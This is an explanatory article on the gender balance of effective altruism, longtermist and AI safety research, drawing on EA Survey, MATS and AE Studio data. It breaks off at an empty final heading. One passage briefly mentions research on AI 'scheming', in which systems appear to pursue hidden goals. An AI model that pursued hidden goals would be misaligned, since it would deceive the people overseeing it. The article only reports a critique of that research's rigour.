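# The gender make-up of effective altruism and existential-risk research, and the claim that it causes blind spots

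## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on what they find. It took shape in Oxford around 2011. Its members have since supplied much of the money and many of the researchers for two neighbouring fields: the study of threats to human survival, and the study of dangers from advanced artificial intelligence. Men are a large majority in all three. Critics, including some who work in these fields, argue that this causes blind spots, and that a different mix of people would study different catastrophes, hope for different futures and listen to different people. A blind spot here means a consideration that a group wrongly neglects because of who its members are.

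### The fields and how they overlap

*Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, reports tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries. Their projects include malaria nets, campaigns against factory farming, pandemic preparedness and AI research. They share an approach to choosing projects, which is to look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected by others, and to give no extra weight to people for being nearby or similar to themselves. People still have to judge how large a problem is and whether anything would help, and the make-up of the group could affect those judgments.

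Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Ordinary appeals to think ahead, about the climate for instance, look decades or perhaps a century forward. Longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad explain in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Many people in EA reject the view, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit*. (The centre, CEA for short, runs the movement's conferences and community programmes.)

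An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity's future could hold. Existential-risk research is the academic and non-profit study of these risks and how to reduce them. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the field's history into three waves. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to carry people beyond the limits of human biology, started the field in the early 2000s. EA longtermists joined after 2009 and brought a concern with creating as much value as possible. The third wave came from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and studies how failures spread through connected systems such as food and health.

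AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that people in the field talk about it as something narrower than all work to reduce harm from AI. Much of what they leave out, such as work on biased or unaccountable systems already in use, is called AI ethics. A topic may therefore be missing from AI safety because AI ethics researchers cover it. But the two groups rarely work together, which weakens this explanation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from the two areas and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one area.

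Effective altruism (EA) and existential-risk research have many people in common. Beard and Torres think a large share of existential-risk scholars, perhaps a significant majority, are effective altruists with longtermist convictions, and they credit EA with helping to found centres such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the EA, longtermist and existential-risk communities as having merged into a single AI safety community with its own forums, career advice and prizes. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique, likewise describes an insular community with overlapping funding networks.

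Money follows a similar pattern, except that most EA funding has gone to global health and development. EA-linked donors dominate AI safety but are a small part of the much bigger global health field. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (the foundation is also the magazine's main funder). But CEA estimates that global health and development received more than 60 per cent of grants from EA-associated organisations between 2012 and 2023. A critic who writes that "EA" neglects the living poor is therefore describing its longtermist wing, or how its priorities are changing, rather than its overall spending.

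The ranking of causes also has consequences outside the field. Many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for that risk are weak, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better uses of the same effort.

### Composition, priorities, error

The claim that a male majority causes blind spots has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

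- **Composition:** the field is mostly male.
- **Priorities:** because of this, its members rank some risks and futures higher than they otherwise would.
- **Error:** the ranking that results is a mistake.

Hardly anyone disputes that most people in effective altruism and existential-risk research are men. Even the broad international panel of 272 AI-risk experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was 68.4 per cent men. The disagreement is over whether this imbalance causes blind spots.

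Suppose a research centre with nine men and one woman ranks AI above engineered pandemics. If a centre with five of each, all from the same degree courses and reading groups, would have produced the same ranking, the gender make-up has made no difference. If the mixed staff would have put pandemics first because they give more weight to people alive today, the make-up has changed the centre's priorities, but nobody has got a fact wrong. The make-up has caused a blind spot if the men's pandemic model assumes that nurses keep coming to work after the schools close, and women on the staff would have pointed out how many nurses would be at home with their children. In that case, the men would accept the correction as soon as they heard it.

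Some critics claim more than others. Beard and Torres write that the field's homogeneity, in gender among other things, has led it to prioritize some issues over others. They write that this doesn't make the views common in EA wrong, but that those views are not widely shared outside the community. Figures on composition don't prove error on their own, and most of the disagreement is about whether the field's composition leads to error.

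A ranking can also be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with gender, in which case recruiting more women would not change it. This makes the claim hard to test, because the men in question have other things in common. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) summarises the complaint from AI ethics as one about highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds. Class, schooling or religion could be causing the blind spots that the critic attributes to sex.

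### How composition could change priorities

The field's gender make-up could plausibly cause blind spots in three ways: women might bring different values, they might know different things, or the group might treat them differently. All three depend on which women one has in mind. Neither the women nor the men who would join an existential-risk centre are a random sample of the population. If everyone who joins already shares the field's outlook, a difference between women and men in the general public may not exist within the field. This is a selection effect, a pattern produced by who joins, is admitted or stays.

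**Values.** Beard and Torres suggest that having more women might mean less plugging of numbers into decision formulas and more interest in other ethical views. They infer this from a 2015 reanalysis of 40 studies, in which men leaned more than women towards utilitarian answers (do whatever produces the most well-being) over deontological ones (keep to certain duties even at a cost).

The difference between men and women is real but very small. In *Men, women…who cares?*, a study of moral cognition, about 10,800 people answered two standard dilemmas. In one, flipping a switch sacrifices one person to save several; in the other, saving them requires pushing a man to his death. Men chose the utilitarian answer more often in both, but the effect sizes (Cramér's V) were only 0.05 for the switch and 0.06 for the push, below the 0.1 threshold for even a "small" effect. If about half the sample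 were women, 0.05 would mean a gap of about four percentage points on the switch dilemma.

It is also unclear what the gap reflects. Someone who refuses to push the man may care less about the lives saved, care more about the rule against killing, or prefer not to act. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews experiments that separate these motives. Women were more sensitive than men to moral rules. They were also more sensitive to consequences in one American study, but the other American study and samples from China and Japan showed no gender difference on that measure. So the dilemmas give little support to the idea that men care more about outcomes.

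One result points the opposite way from Beard and Torres's suggestion. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* reports that women agreed more than men with impartial beneficence, the part of utilitarianism that asks people to help strangers as readily as those close to them. The gap came from items on impartiality, failing to help and donating. Impartial beneficence is the part of utilitarianism closest to EA, so if the field had more women, its members might hold its founding commitment more firmly.

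None of this settles what happens inside the field, so researchers would need to ask its members how much weight they give to future people, animals or tiny chances of enormous outcomes. The values route would gain support if women and men answered differently, if they also ranked causes differently, and if the difference in rankings were smaller between women and men with the same values. If women and men in the field answered alike, the values route would be ruled out, at least for the kind of women who now join.

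**Experience and knowledge.** People notice what their lives have made familiar, as with the nurses in the example. One version of this argument concerns exposure to harm. Bristow and colleagues report critics' charge that well-off researchers focus on extinction because a lesser AI disaster would be unlikely to affect them. The best evidence for this route would be a record of cases in which a woman raised a factor her male colleagues had missed, and they changed an estimate as a result. The evidence would be stronger if women did this more often than men with the same training. It would count against the route if the missing factor was already in literature the men had read, or if men from another discipline or class supplied it just as often.

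A group can contain people who know better and still fail to listen to them. *Why & How to Make Progress on Diversity & Inclusion in EA*, a post from within the movement, argues that EA should engage anyone who wants to do the most good, and that it has been losing some of them through gender-based exclusion unrelated to the work. Informal hiring could exclude women even without hostility. Transformer quotes a researcher who found it far easier to hire someone they already knew than to vet a stranger, and in a mostly male network the people already known will mostly be men. Beard and Torres also raise the possibility that critics of EA have censored themselves for fear that funding would go elsewhere.

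Evidence for the treatment route would include reviewers rating the same proposal lower when it carries a woman's name, or women leaving more often than equally involved men. This would show unfair treatment, but the claim about priorities also requires that the people who left or were ignored would have ranked the risks differently. If this route is the right explanation, hiring more women would change little until people listened to them.

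### Error, or a difference in values

Some disagreements about priorities are about facts, so one side is closer to the truth, even if nobody can yet tell which. Bristow and colleagues trace the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics to one such disagreement. People on the safety side expect that somebody will eventually be able to build AI agents beyond human control, while people on the ethics side think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) adds another, about whether anyone can usefully work now on systems that do not yet exist.

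Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Bristow and colleagues find that the values in safety research are mainly utilitarian. It aims to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, whereas AI ethics research gives priority to those who are worst off. They allow that differences in background and privilege may partly explain this split. If so, the make-up of each field has changed its priorities, but neither side is necessarily wrong.

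A rough test is to tell people what they have left out and see whether they revise the ranking by their own standards. The pandemic modellers would. A longtermist who hears that most people care more about the living than about the unborn may well say they already knew that and keep the ranking. Some philosophers think values can also be mistaken, and on their view the longtermist could still be wrong, but we couldn't find that out by counting the women in the field.

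Differences in values can still be grounds for complaint. Beard and Torres object that a narrow group claims to work on behalf of all humanity. Their objection is about who has the right to choose, so it could be valid whether or not the group has a blind spot.

### Where an argument comes from

The fact that mostly men make an argument does not refute it. Cremer and Kemp, two of the field's sharper critics, say in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that how representative a view is gives no evidence of whether it is right.

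A group's privilege cannot show by itself which way its members are biased, or how strongly. For that one has to look at the arguments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) observes that AI researchers are unrepresentative, wealthy and used to gaining from technology, and suggests that they may therefore play down its harms. Critics of AI safety start from a similarly privileged group and conclude that its members exaggerate the danger of extinction.

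The origins of people's beliefs affect how much weight their agreement deserves. Suppose ten people are each right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they all say yes, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1 if they judged independently, but only 7 to 3 if nine of them merely adopted the tenth's reasoning. A community whose members share their reading, friends and funders falls somewhere between these cases, and sharing a sex may make their judgements less independent or make no difference. Either way, their consensus is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be, which is a reason to have someone outside the community check the argument again.

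Transformer describes a case of this, in which a team of researchers compared studies of "scheming", where AI systems appear to pursue hidden goals, with the ape-language research of about fifty years ago, whose researchers had read too much into what their animals did. The team pointed out that a small, close-knit group already worried about rogue AI had written most of the scheming papers. They asked for more rigorous experiments and more careful claims, but did not conclude that the risk was imaginary.

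## How many women work in effective altruism, longtermist organisations and AI safety?

Women make up about a quarter of respondents to the main survey of effective altruists. Their share is probably lower in technical AI safety research, although it is growing among applicants to the field. Nearly all these figures describe people who chose to respond or apply, so they are better evidence that men are the majority than of how large that majority is.

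### The EA Survey

Most figures on the movement come from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. Anyone who broadly identifies with EA, or is involved with it "however loosely", can take part and pass the link on. Of the 2,078 respondents in 2024, 1,916 answered the question about gender. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have shifted each percentage if the respondents were a random sample of the movement.

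| Year | Answered the gender question | Men, % | Women, % | Other, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 863 | 75.9 (73.1–78.8) | 22.5 (19.7–25.4) | 1.6 |
| 2015 | 1,911 | 73.8 (71.8–75.8) | 24.2 (22.2–26.2) | 2.0 |
| 2017 | 1,160 | 71.8 (69.2–74.5) | 26.1 (23.5–28.8) | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9 (66.1–69.7) | 29.8 (28.0–31.6) | 2.4 |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2 (68.2–72.2) | 27.5 (25.5–29.5) | 2.3 |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5 (68.3–72.8) | 26.5 (24.2–28.8) | 3.0 |
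| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2 (64.6–67.9) | 29.3 (27.6–31.0) | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8 (66.7–70.9) | 26.3 (24.2–28.4) | 4.9 |

The last column combines non-binary respondents (4 per cent in 2024) with people who described their gender in their own words (0.9 per cent).

Men's share fell by eight points between 2014 and 2018 and has been roughly flat since, at between 66 and 71 per cent. Women's share peaked at just under 30 per cent in 2018 but had returned to its 2017 level by 2024. Nearly all of the three-point drop in men's share since 2017 was therefore offset by a rise in the "other" column.

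Women's share also fell by three percentage points between 2022 and 2024, slightly more than chance would usually produce between two random samples of this size. But the number of respondents fell by about 40 per cent, so the drop may only reflect a change in who took the survey. People who joined recently are less likely to be men than people who joined early, which suggests that women's share has risen over the longer run. *EA Survey 2022* reported the same pattern.

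The 2024 wave was still current in February 2026, when Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* used it to describe the movement's priorities. The survey team had planned the next full wave for 2026.

Respondents have much in common besides their sex, which makes any effect of gender hard to isolate. In 2024, 75 per cent were white and the median age was 31. About 70 per cent leaned left politically and 4.5 per cent leaned right. Almost 30 per cent of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25.

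### How far to trust the survey

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* states in its summary that the survey does not sample at random. Random sampling would require a list of effective altruists, which doesn't exist. People drift in and out of the movement, and many who give to its charities or read its forums may never have thought of themselves as members.

If a census shows that half of adults are women but only 40 per cent of a poll's respondents are, the pollster can usually correct the sample by giving each woman's answers more weight. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* explains that this doesn't work for EA because there are few or no benchmarks to weight towards. Many people also don't respond, and the response rate probably varies between groups. In one early wave, 2,408 people loaded the survey page, and fewer than half answered whether they considered themselves effective altruists.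 The team suspects that less involved people are especially likely to be missing, but that doesn't show whether the survey has too few women or too many.

The 2024 survey found that 26 per cent of respondents were women, but the true share could be several points higher or lower if women and men respond at different rates. For example, if 35 per cent of effective altruists are women, but a woman is two-thirds as likely as a man to fill in the survey, women would make up 26 per cent of respondents. A true share of only 19 per cent would produce the same result if women were one and a half times as likely as men to respond. Small changes from one wave to the next therefore don't mean much.

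The male majority is much harder to attribute to different response rates. If the movement had as many women as men, men would have to be about 2.6 times as likely as women to respond. That is possible, but nobody has offered a reason to expect such a large difference.

A smaller survey found a similar imbalance. AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI safety research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists who each spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Men outnumbered women by roughly two to one, according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. This result is only partly independent of the EA Survey, because AE Studio recruited through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites popular in the movement, and so probably missed many of the same people.

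### AI safety researchers

AE Studio ran a parallel survey of people working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 respondents, with almost nine men for every woman.

The sample was broad in some ways. It included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as small non-profits, and 18 per cent of respondents led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. But a ratio of nine men to one woman in a group of 125 means only about a dozen women. Even with random sampling, the true share of women could have been anywhere from 6 to 17 per cent, and AE Studio had again relied on volunteers from two websites. Technical alignment research was probably more male than EA as a whole in 2024, but the survey is too imprecise to show whether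 the ratio was nine to one or six to one.

In the winter 2023–24 programme of MATS, a large fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, men outnumbered women by 4.6 to 1 among applicants and by 4 to 1 among admitted scholars. Among mentors, the established researchers who supervise the scholars, the ratio was 12 to 1.

The applicant pool has since become less male. In summer 2024 there were 2.6 men to every woman, a large change for a single round. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, an analysis of MATS application records, gives figures for later rounds. In cohort 7.0, women were 126 of the 517 applicants with a recorded gender, or 24 per cent. Their share rose to 27 per cent in cohort 8.0, 29 per cent in cohort 9.0 and 31 per cent (430 of 1,373) in cohort 10.0, for summer 2026. Over those four cohorts the number of women applying more than tripled, while the number of men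 grew to about two and a half times its earlier level.

It is unclear who published this analysis. It is one of 31 in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which names no author and is on a general web-hosting service rather than MATS's own website. Whoever wrote it had access to internal records and was advising on the next selection round, so it probably came from MATS or somebody working with MATS. Some of the commentary is careless. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, from the same set, states that the share of applicants whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree has grown, but the table beside that claim shows it falling from 44 to 35 per cent. The counts by gender are more believable, partly because they are close to the ratio MATS itself gave for summer 2024.

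Gender is also missing for 41 per cent of the 878 completed applications in cohort 7.0 and 38 per cent of the 2,210 in cohort 10.0. Because these percentages are similar, the rise in women's share is unlikely to come just from more people answering the question. It could still be misleading if men had become more reluctant to answer than women.

The applicant figures also don't measure how many women work in the field. Among applicants who met the mentors' bar for admission, women's share was 30 per cent in cohort 7.0, then 21, 31 and 28 per cent, with no clear trend. The groups were small (107 people in the largest), so a few different decisions would change the percentages. Even if women's share of applicants keeps rising, it would take years to affect their share of mentors.

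The share of women also depends on who counts as an AI safety researcher. MATS applicants and LessWrong readers belong to the close-knit community that critics have in mind, but that community now produces only a small part of the published research. In one database of AI safety work, five of the nine papers from 2019 were backed by an established safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The gender mix may be different among the people writing the other papers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, used a broad expert panel with about the same share of men as EA.

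### Neighbouring fields

Technical AI safety draws many of its recruits from computer science, where women are also a minority. They earn 23 per cent of American bachelor's degrees in computer and information science, according to NGCP's *The State of Girls in STEM* (2026). WIA Report's *The Large Gender Gap in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines* (2024) puts their share of doctorates in electrical and computer engineering at 18.9 per cent in 2023, when they earned 47.5 per cent of all American research doctorates.

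The share of women is similar in published AI research. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) covers 15,337 papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Women were first author on 23.2 per cent of the papers and last author, often the senior researcher, on 21.7 per cent. In library and information science, the study's comparison field, women were 37.4 per cent of first authors.

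Women's share of the wider AI workforce is somewhat higher in a few countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) identifies relatively high shares of women among AI researchers and developers in Saudi Arabia (32.3 per cent), Australia (30.1) and Canada (29.6), but reports that no country is near parity.

Recent hiring in the United States is less balanced than those countries' workforces. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026) reports LinkedIn data in which women were 26 per cent of people hired into AI roles in 2025, against 50 per cent of those hired into other roles. Women were 18 per cent of those hired as "Member of Technical Staff", the title that several leading AI companies give their researchers and engineers. CIO Dive, also reporting on LinkedIn data, gives a smaller gap on a different measure, with women's share of AI roles about ten percentage points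 below their share of other roles.

Women make up a larger share of the MATS applicant pool than one would expect from these computer science figures, but a smaller share of AE Studio's alignment sample. If the alignment figure is roughly right, the supply of computer science graduates doesn't fully explain the low share of women in alignment.

Computer science is a poor comparison for EA as a whole, even though women's share is about the same in both, because much of what effective altruists do is not computing.

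Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, looked up 50 prominent authors on each of 15 topics in AI language research and recorded the pronouns that they or their institutions used. Women made up 34 per cent of authors on the three topics related to fairness (bias, fairness and ethics) and an average of 18 per cent on the other 12, which included language models and machine translation.

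A search engine's ranking determined which authors counted as prominent, so neither figure is exact, but the difference is too large to be due to chance in samples of 150 and 600. Tint did not study AI safety. If the pattern holds there too, the AI ethics researchers who accuse AI safety of a narrow outlook come from a field with a considerably higher share of women. Men and women would then already be choosing different topics at different rates before anyone in AI safety ranked any risks.

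### Money and decisions

The EA Survey counts every respondent equally, whether they are a student who joined a reading group last month or a grantmaker who allocates millions of dollars. Critics who say that men set the field's priorities are mostly concerned with people like the grantmaker.

In the 2024 survey, men were more likely than women to be pursuing research or "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Women were more likely to be building communities, working in communication or learning to run organisations. Arguments about which risks matter most come mainly from researchers, so women probably make up less than 26 per cent of the people making them.

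Men were also more likely than women to name giving as their main way of doing good (29.3 per cent against 21.1 per cent). If those rates hold for everyone who stated a gender, women are a little over a fifth of the men and women who mainly give. That share doesn't reflect how much each person donates, which matters a great deal because a few foundations supply so much of the money. Coefficient Giving appears in the acknowledgements of 120 AI safety papers. The next most frequent philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

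Effective altruists in AE Studio's survey rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, and only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. AE Studio infers that major funders such as Coefficient Giving give existential risk more weight than ordinary members do. If so, recruiting more women as members might have little effect on which grants are made.

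The selection process at MATS shows how a few advisers' tastes can affect which research projects exist a year later. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 researchers applied to be mentors, and 12 advisers from research groups, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated them from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. The mentors then selected scholars, who often chose their own projects, in what MATS calls a "chain of trust".

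MATS has named ten of those advisers and five more who joined for summer 2025. Twelve of the fifteen have first names that usually belong to men, and the other three have names that both sexes use. First names are a weak guide to an individual's gender, and two of the original advisers asked to remain anonymous. Even so, the group seems at least as male as the mentors it helps to choose.

Company boards also give a few people a lot of influence. Women held 15 per cent of the board seats at 140 of the best-funded private AI companies based in California, according to an analysis reported by Fortune (2025), and more than 40 per cent of the boards had no women. Most of these companies have nothing to do with longtermism, so the figures are better evidence about the industry that AI safety researchers are trying to influence than about the researchers' own institutions.

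The published results of the EA Survey and the AE Studio surveys don't give the make-up of staff, boards or grantmakers at longtermist organisations. Applying the 26 per cent figure to those groups would be a guess, and the MATS figures suggest it would be too high for the senior groups. The organisations could find out by surveying their own people. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors and is not a longtermist organisation, does this every year. Its *2025 Diversity Survey Results* (2025) describes the third such survey, which asked staff about gender, race and disability, and about how they felt they were treated.

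## Why are there fewer women than men?

Most of the gap between women and men appears early. Women are less likely than men to have heard of effective altruism, to come back after a first event, or to apply for training in AI safety. Women and men who apply to MATS, an AI safety training program, get in at about the same rate. Women already in the movement seem slightly less satisfied than men and slightly less sure of staying, but nobody has shown that they drop out faster.

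The cause of the gender gap matters because critics say the male majority shaped the field's priorities, but the priorities may instead have attracted more men than women. For example, a movement might be founded on the rule that you should help two strangers rather than one if you can't help all three. If that rule appeals to more men than women, the movement will be mostly male because of its priorities. Recruiting more women who like the rule would not change those priorities.

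Alternatively, women who would like the rule just as much as men do may never hear of the movement, or may quit because of how men there treat them. Better publicity or better behaviour would then bring in more women, and any change in priorities would depend on what those women thought. Both explanations could be partly true. For example, a mostly male group of founders may have picked a rule that then attracted mostly men.

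### Joining

Some of the gap exists because fewer women than men have heard of EA. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism* found that 7.6 per cent of American men and 5.8 per cent of women had heard of it on a lenient test, and 3.0 and 2.1 per cent on a strict one. If everyone who had heard of EA were equally likely to join, women would be 41 to 43 per cent of members instead of about a quarter. A Rethink Priorities poll of about 5,600 American adults in early 2025 also found that more men than women knew of the movement.

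In the 2024 EA Survey, women and men also reported different routes into effective altruism. The last column of the table is approximate because it combines their answers with the number of women and men in the survey.

| Where they first heard of EA | Women, % | Men, % | Women among the men and women who came this way, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 25.5 | 15.2 | 39 |
| Local or university group | 11.4 | 7.2 | 38 |
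| 80,000 Hours (careers advice) | 19.5 | 14.3 | 34 |
| Podcast | 4.4 | 8.3 | 17 |
| LessWrong | 3.6 | 7.7 | 15 |
| GiveWell (charity evaluator) | 2.3 | 4.9 | 15 |
| Astral Codex Ten (blog) | 3.4 | 9.9 | 12 |

LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten bring far more men than women into EA, but they account for little of the overall imbalance. Excluding everyone who first heard of EA through either site would raise women's share of the men and women in the survey from 28 to 30 per cent. Even personal contact, the most balanced route in the table, brought in about three men for every two women.

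The gap may exist partly because EA's ideas appeal to more men than women. Researchers studying what draws people to EA identified two weakly related traits. Expansive altruism is the willingness to spend your own time or money on distant strangers. Effectiveness-focus is the willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even if that means passing over someone you would rather help. Among 534 Americans, women scored slightly higher on expansive altruism (a correlation of 0.12) and men scored higher on effectiveness-focus (0.21).

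EA should appeal most to people with both traits, and fewer women than men had both. Women were 46 per cent of the sample, but only 27 per cent of the 75 people who averaged at least 5 out of 7 on each scale. Women make up almost the same share of EA Survey respondents.

The match is suggestive, but 27 per cent of 75 is only 20 women, and with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from 18 to 38 per cent. Women were 40 per cent of the 15 people who averaged 6 or more. The researchers had also dropped questions that didn't predict interest in EA, so the scales partly measure that interest rather than explain it.

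A survey that put the same questions to 226 effective altruists found no robust difference between women and men on either trait. A selection effect would produce this result, but members might also have absorbed the movement's values after joining.

Other evidence suggests that women like EA's ideas at least as much as men do. In the *Kagan and Fitz survey*, participants divided money between causes and answered questions about charity, personality and morals. A reader of *Why do EA events attract more men than women?*, a report on the movement's London group, cites the survey as showing that women were more open to EA's ideas, even after allowing for how generous they said they were. Another reader objects that the survey measured goodwill towards charity in general rather than commitment to doing the most good. The two sets of results are compatible if women are somewhat keener on helping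 strangers and men on ranking the ways to do it.

For technical AI safety, what people studied probably matters more than these traits. Women earn less than a quarter of American computer science degrees, and MATS scores applicants to its main technical track partly on the skills those degrees teach. Technical skill makes up 35 per cent of the score, and that portion is divided between machine-learning engineering (50 per cent), software engineering (30 per cent) and mathematics (20 per cent).

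Research skill makes up another 50 per cent of the score, but reviewers multiply that part by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is far from the projects on offer. A good researcher from an unrelated subject could lose 20 points out of 100 before anyone looked at their code. People who know this may not apply.

### Admission

MATS has the best data on what happens to women who do apply. The table shows the percentage of applicants who met the mentors' standard for a place, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. For cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, the analysts had to estimate the percentages from other records.

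| Cohort | Women who passed, % | Men who passed, % |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 11.1 (6.7–17.8) | 8.2 (5.9–11.4) |
| 8.0 | 5.3 (3.0–9.0) | 7.0 (5.2–9.4) |
| 9.0 | 10.2 (6.8–15.2) | 9.3 (7.0–12.2) |
| 10.0 | 7.0 (4.9–9.8) | 8.3 (6.7–10.2) |

Women did better than men in two rounds and worse in the other two, and the intervals overlap in all four. Each research group reviewed its own applicants until cohort 10.0, when MATS moved to a central review that hid some applicant information from reviewers. Women's pass rate in that round was slightly below men's, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

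Over all four rounds, 77 of 989 women (7.8 per cent) and 194 of 2,376 men (8.2 per cent) passed. Allowing for chance, the real difference could be up to about 2.4 percentage points against women or 1.6 in their favour. With pass rates this low, 2.4 points would be a serious disadvantage, so the figures make a large bias unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

Equal pass rates also don't prove equal treatment. If only unusually well-qualified women apply, they should pass more often than men, so equal rates could hide a bias against them. To check this, MATS would have to compare the pass rates of women and men with similar scores on anonymously marked work.

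Some EA organisations have removed names from the early stages of hiring. Several report that this did not seem to help more people from under-represented groups advance. That fits the MATS results, because hiding names can't help women who never applied.

### Leaving

Women and men first came to EA London's events in roughly equal numbers, but far fewer women became regulars. *Why do EA events attract more men than women?* gives attendance figures for 2016 to 2018. Women were 481 of the 954 people who came exactly once, but only 12 of the 56 who came seven times or more. About 20 per cent of women came back at least once, compared with 31 per cent of men.

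Some women who stopped coming to events may have lost interest in the socials rather than in EA. Women were about as likely as men to attend talks and reading groups, but much less likely to attend socials and strategy meetings.

The report's author then held focus groups with the most regular attendees, four men and three women (including the author). Both groups came for the ideas and the company and complained about the time it took, though the women stressed the time more. The women mentioned some sexual harassment and discomfort with anti-feminist views, but said these were not a major factor in whether they came. But these women had stayed, and the author recommended interviewing women who had stopped coming, whose reasons might be quite different.

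Among people involved enough to fill in the EA Survey, men are only slightly more satisfied with the community than everyone else, and rate themselves only slightly more likely to stay involved. In 2024 men rated their satisfaction at 7.24 out of 10 on average, and everyone else rated it at 6.88. Men rated their likelihood of still being involved in three years at 5.58 on a seven-point scale, on average, and everyone else rated theirs at 5.41. The gaps in *EA Survey 2022* were about the same size. "Everyone else" includes non-binary people, so the figures for women alone could be somewhat different.

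Priorities may also affect who stays. In the 2022 survey, people who more strongly favoured longtermist over near-term causes tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.25) and to think they were more likely to stay (0.29). If people who disagree with the movement's direction leave, those who remain will agree with each other more, even if nobody changes their mind.

This doesn't fully explain the gender gap, which remained when the survey team compared people with similar priorities and engagement. The link may also have weakened. In 2024, people's ranking of AI risk or global poverty made little difference to whether they expected to stay.

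The survey can't directly show why people leave, because most of those who have left don't answer it. The closest evidence is about what stops people getting more involved. According to WANBAM, a mentoring organisation, women in the 2019 survey were twice as likely as men to name a lack of diversity or welcomingness as a barrier. They were also more likely to say that personal contact kept them in the movement, and such contact may be harder for them to find in a mostly male group.

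### Why newer cohorts contain more women

In the EA Survey, women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of people who joined earlier. This may mean that the movement has become better at recruiting women, or that it has always recruited them at the same rate but lost them faster than men.

Suppose 50 women and 50 men join every year, and each year a fifth of the remaining women and a tenth of the remaining men leave. After three years, a cohort has about 26 women and 36 men left, so it is 41 per cent women, while the newest cohort is still half women. Recruitment has not changed, but anyone looking at a single survey would think it had become more balanced.

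Comparing the same cohort in successive surveys can show whether women leave faster than men. If they do, the group that joined in 2018 should have a higher share of men in the 2022 survey than in the 2020 one. The survey team made this comparison in 2022 and found no consistent sign that women were dropping out faster.

That supports better recruitment as the explanation, and so does the change in how people find EA. LessWrong introduced 39 per cent of respondents to the movement in 2014 but fewer than 10 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, the share introduced by 80,000 Hours, which brings in a higher proportion of women, rose from under 5 per cent to 16 per cent. But each cohort is small, so the team could easily have missed a modest difference in dropout.

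The London attendance figures are compatible with this. Someone who attends only one event will probably not fill in the EA Survey, so women could be leaving in large numbers before they appear in it.

In their report on the 2024 survey, the team promised to look at dropout by gender in a future post. Their later reports on how people get involved and how satisfied they are don't include this analysis. They have data that would help, because over 90 per cent of respondents in 2022 and 2024 logged in or gave an email address. The team has already used these details to follow people with different political views from one survey to the next.

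However, about three-quarters of the 2022 respondents in that analysis could not be traced in 2024, and many of them may have skipped the survey or used a new email address. Estimates of how many people stay in EA for four or five years vary widely for reasons like this. *EA Survey 2018 Series* gives about 60 per cent from one method, 16 per cent from matching email addresses, and 74 per cent from records of people who had pledged to donate.

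Better evidence would come from registering people when they first join a group or course, then contacting all of them every year, including those who leave. Academic researchers are easier to follow because they publish. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (Zhao, 2025) tracked 78,216 psychologists through their publications. Women are the majority of psychology's students and early-career researchers, but they are less likely than men to remain active in research. AI safety authors could be studied in the same way, although few have been publishing for long.

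### Attempts to change the ratio

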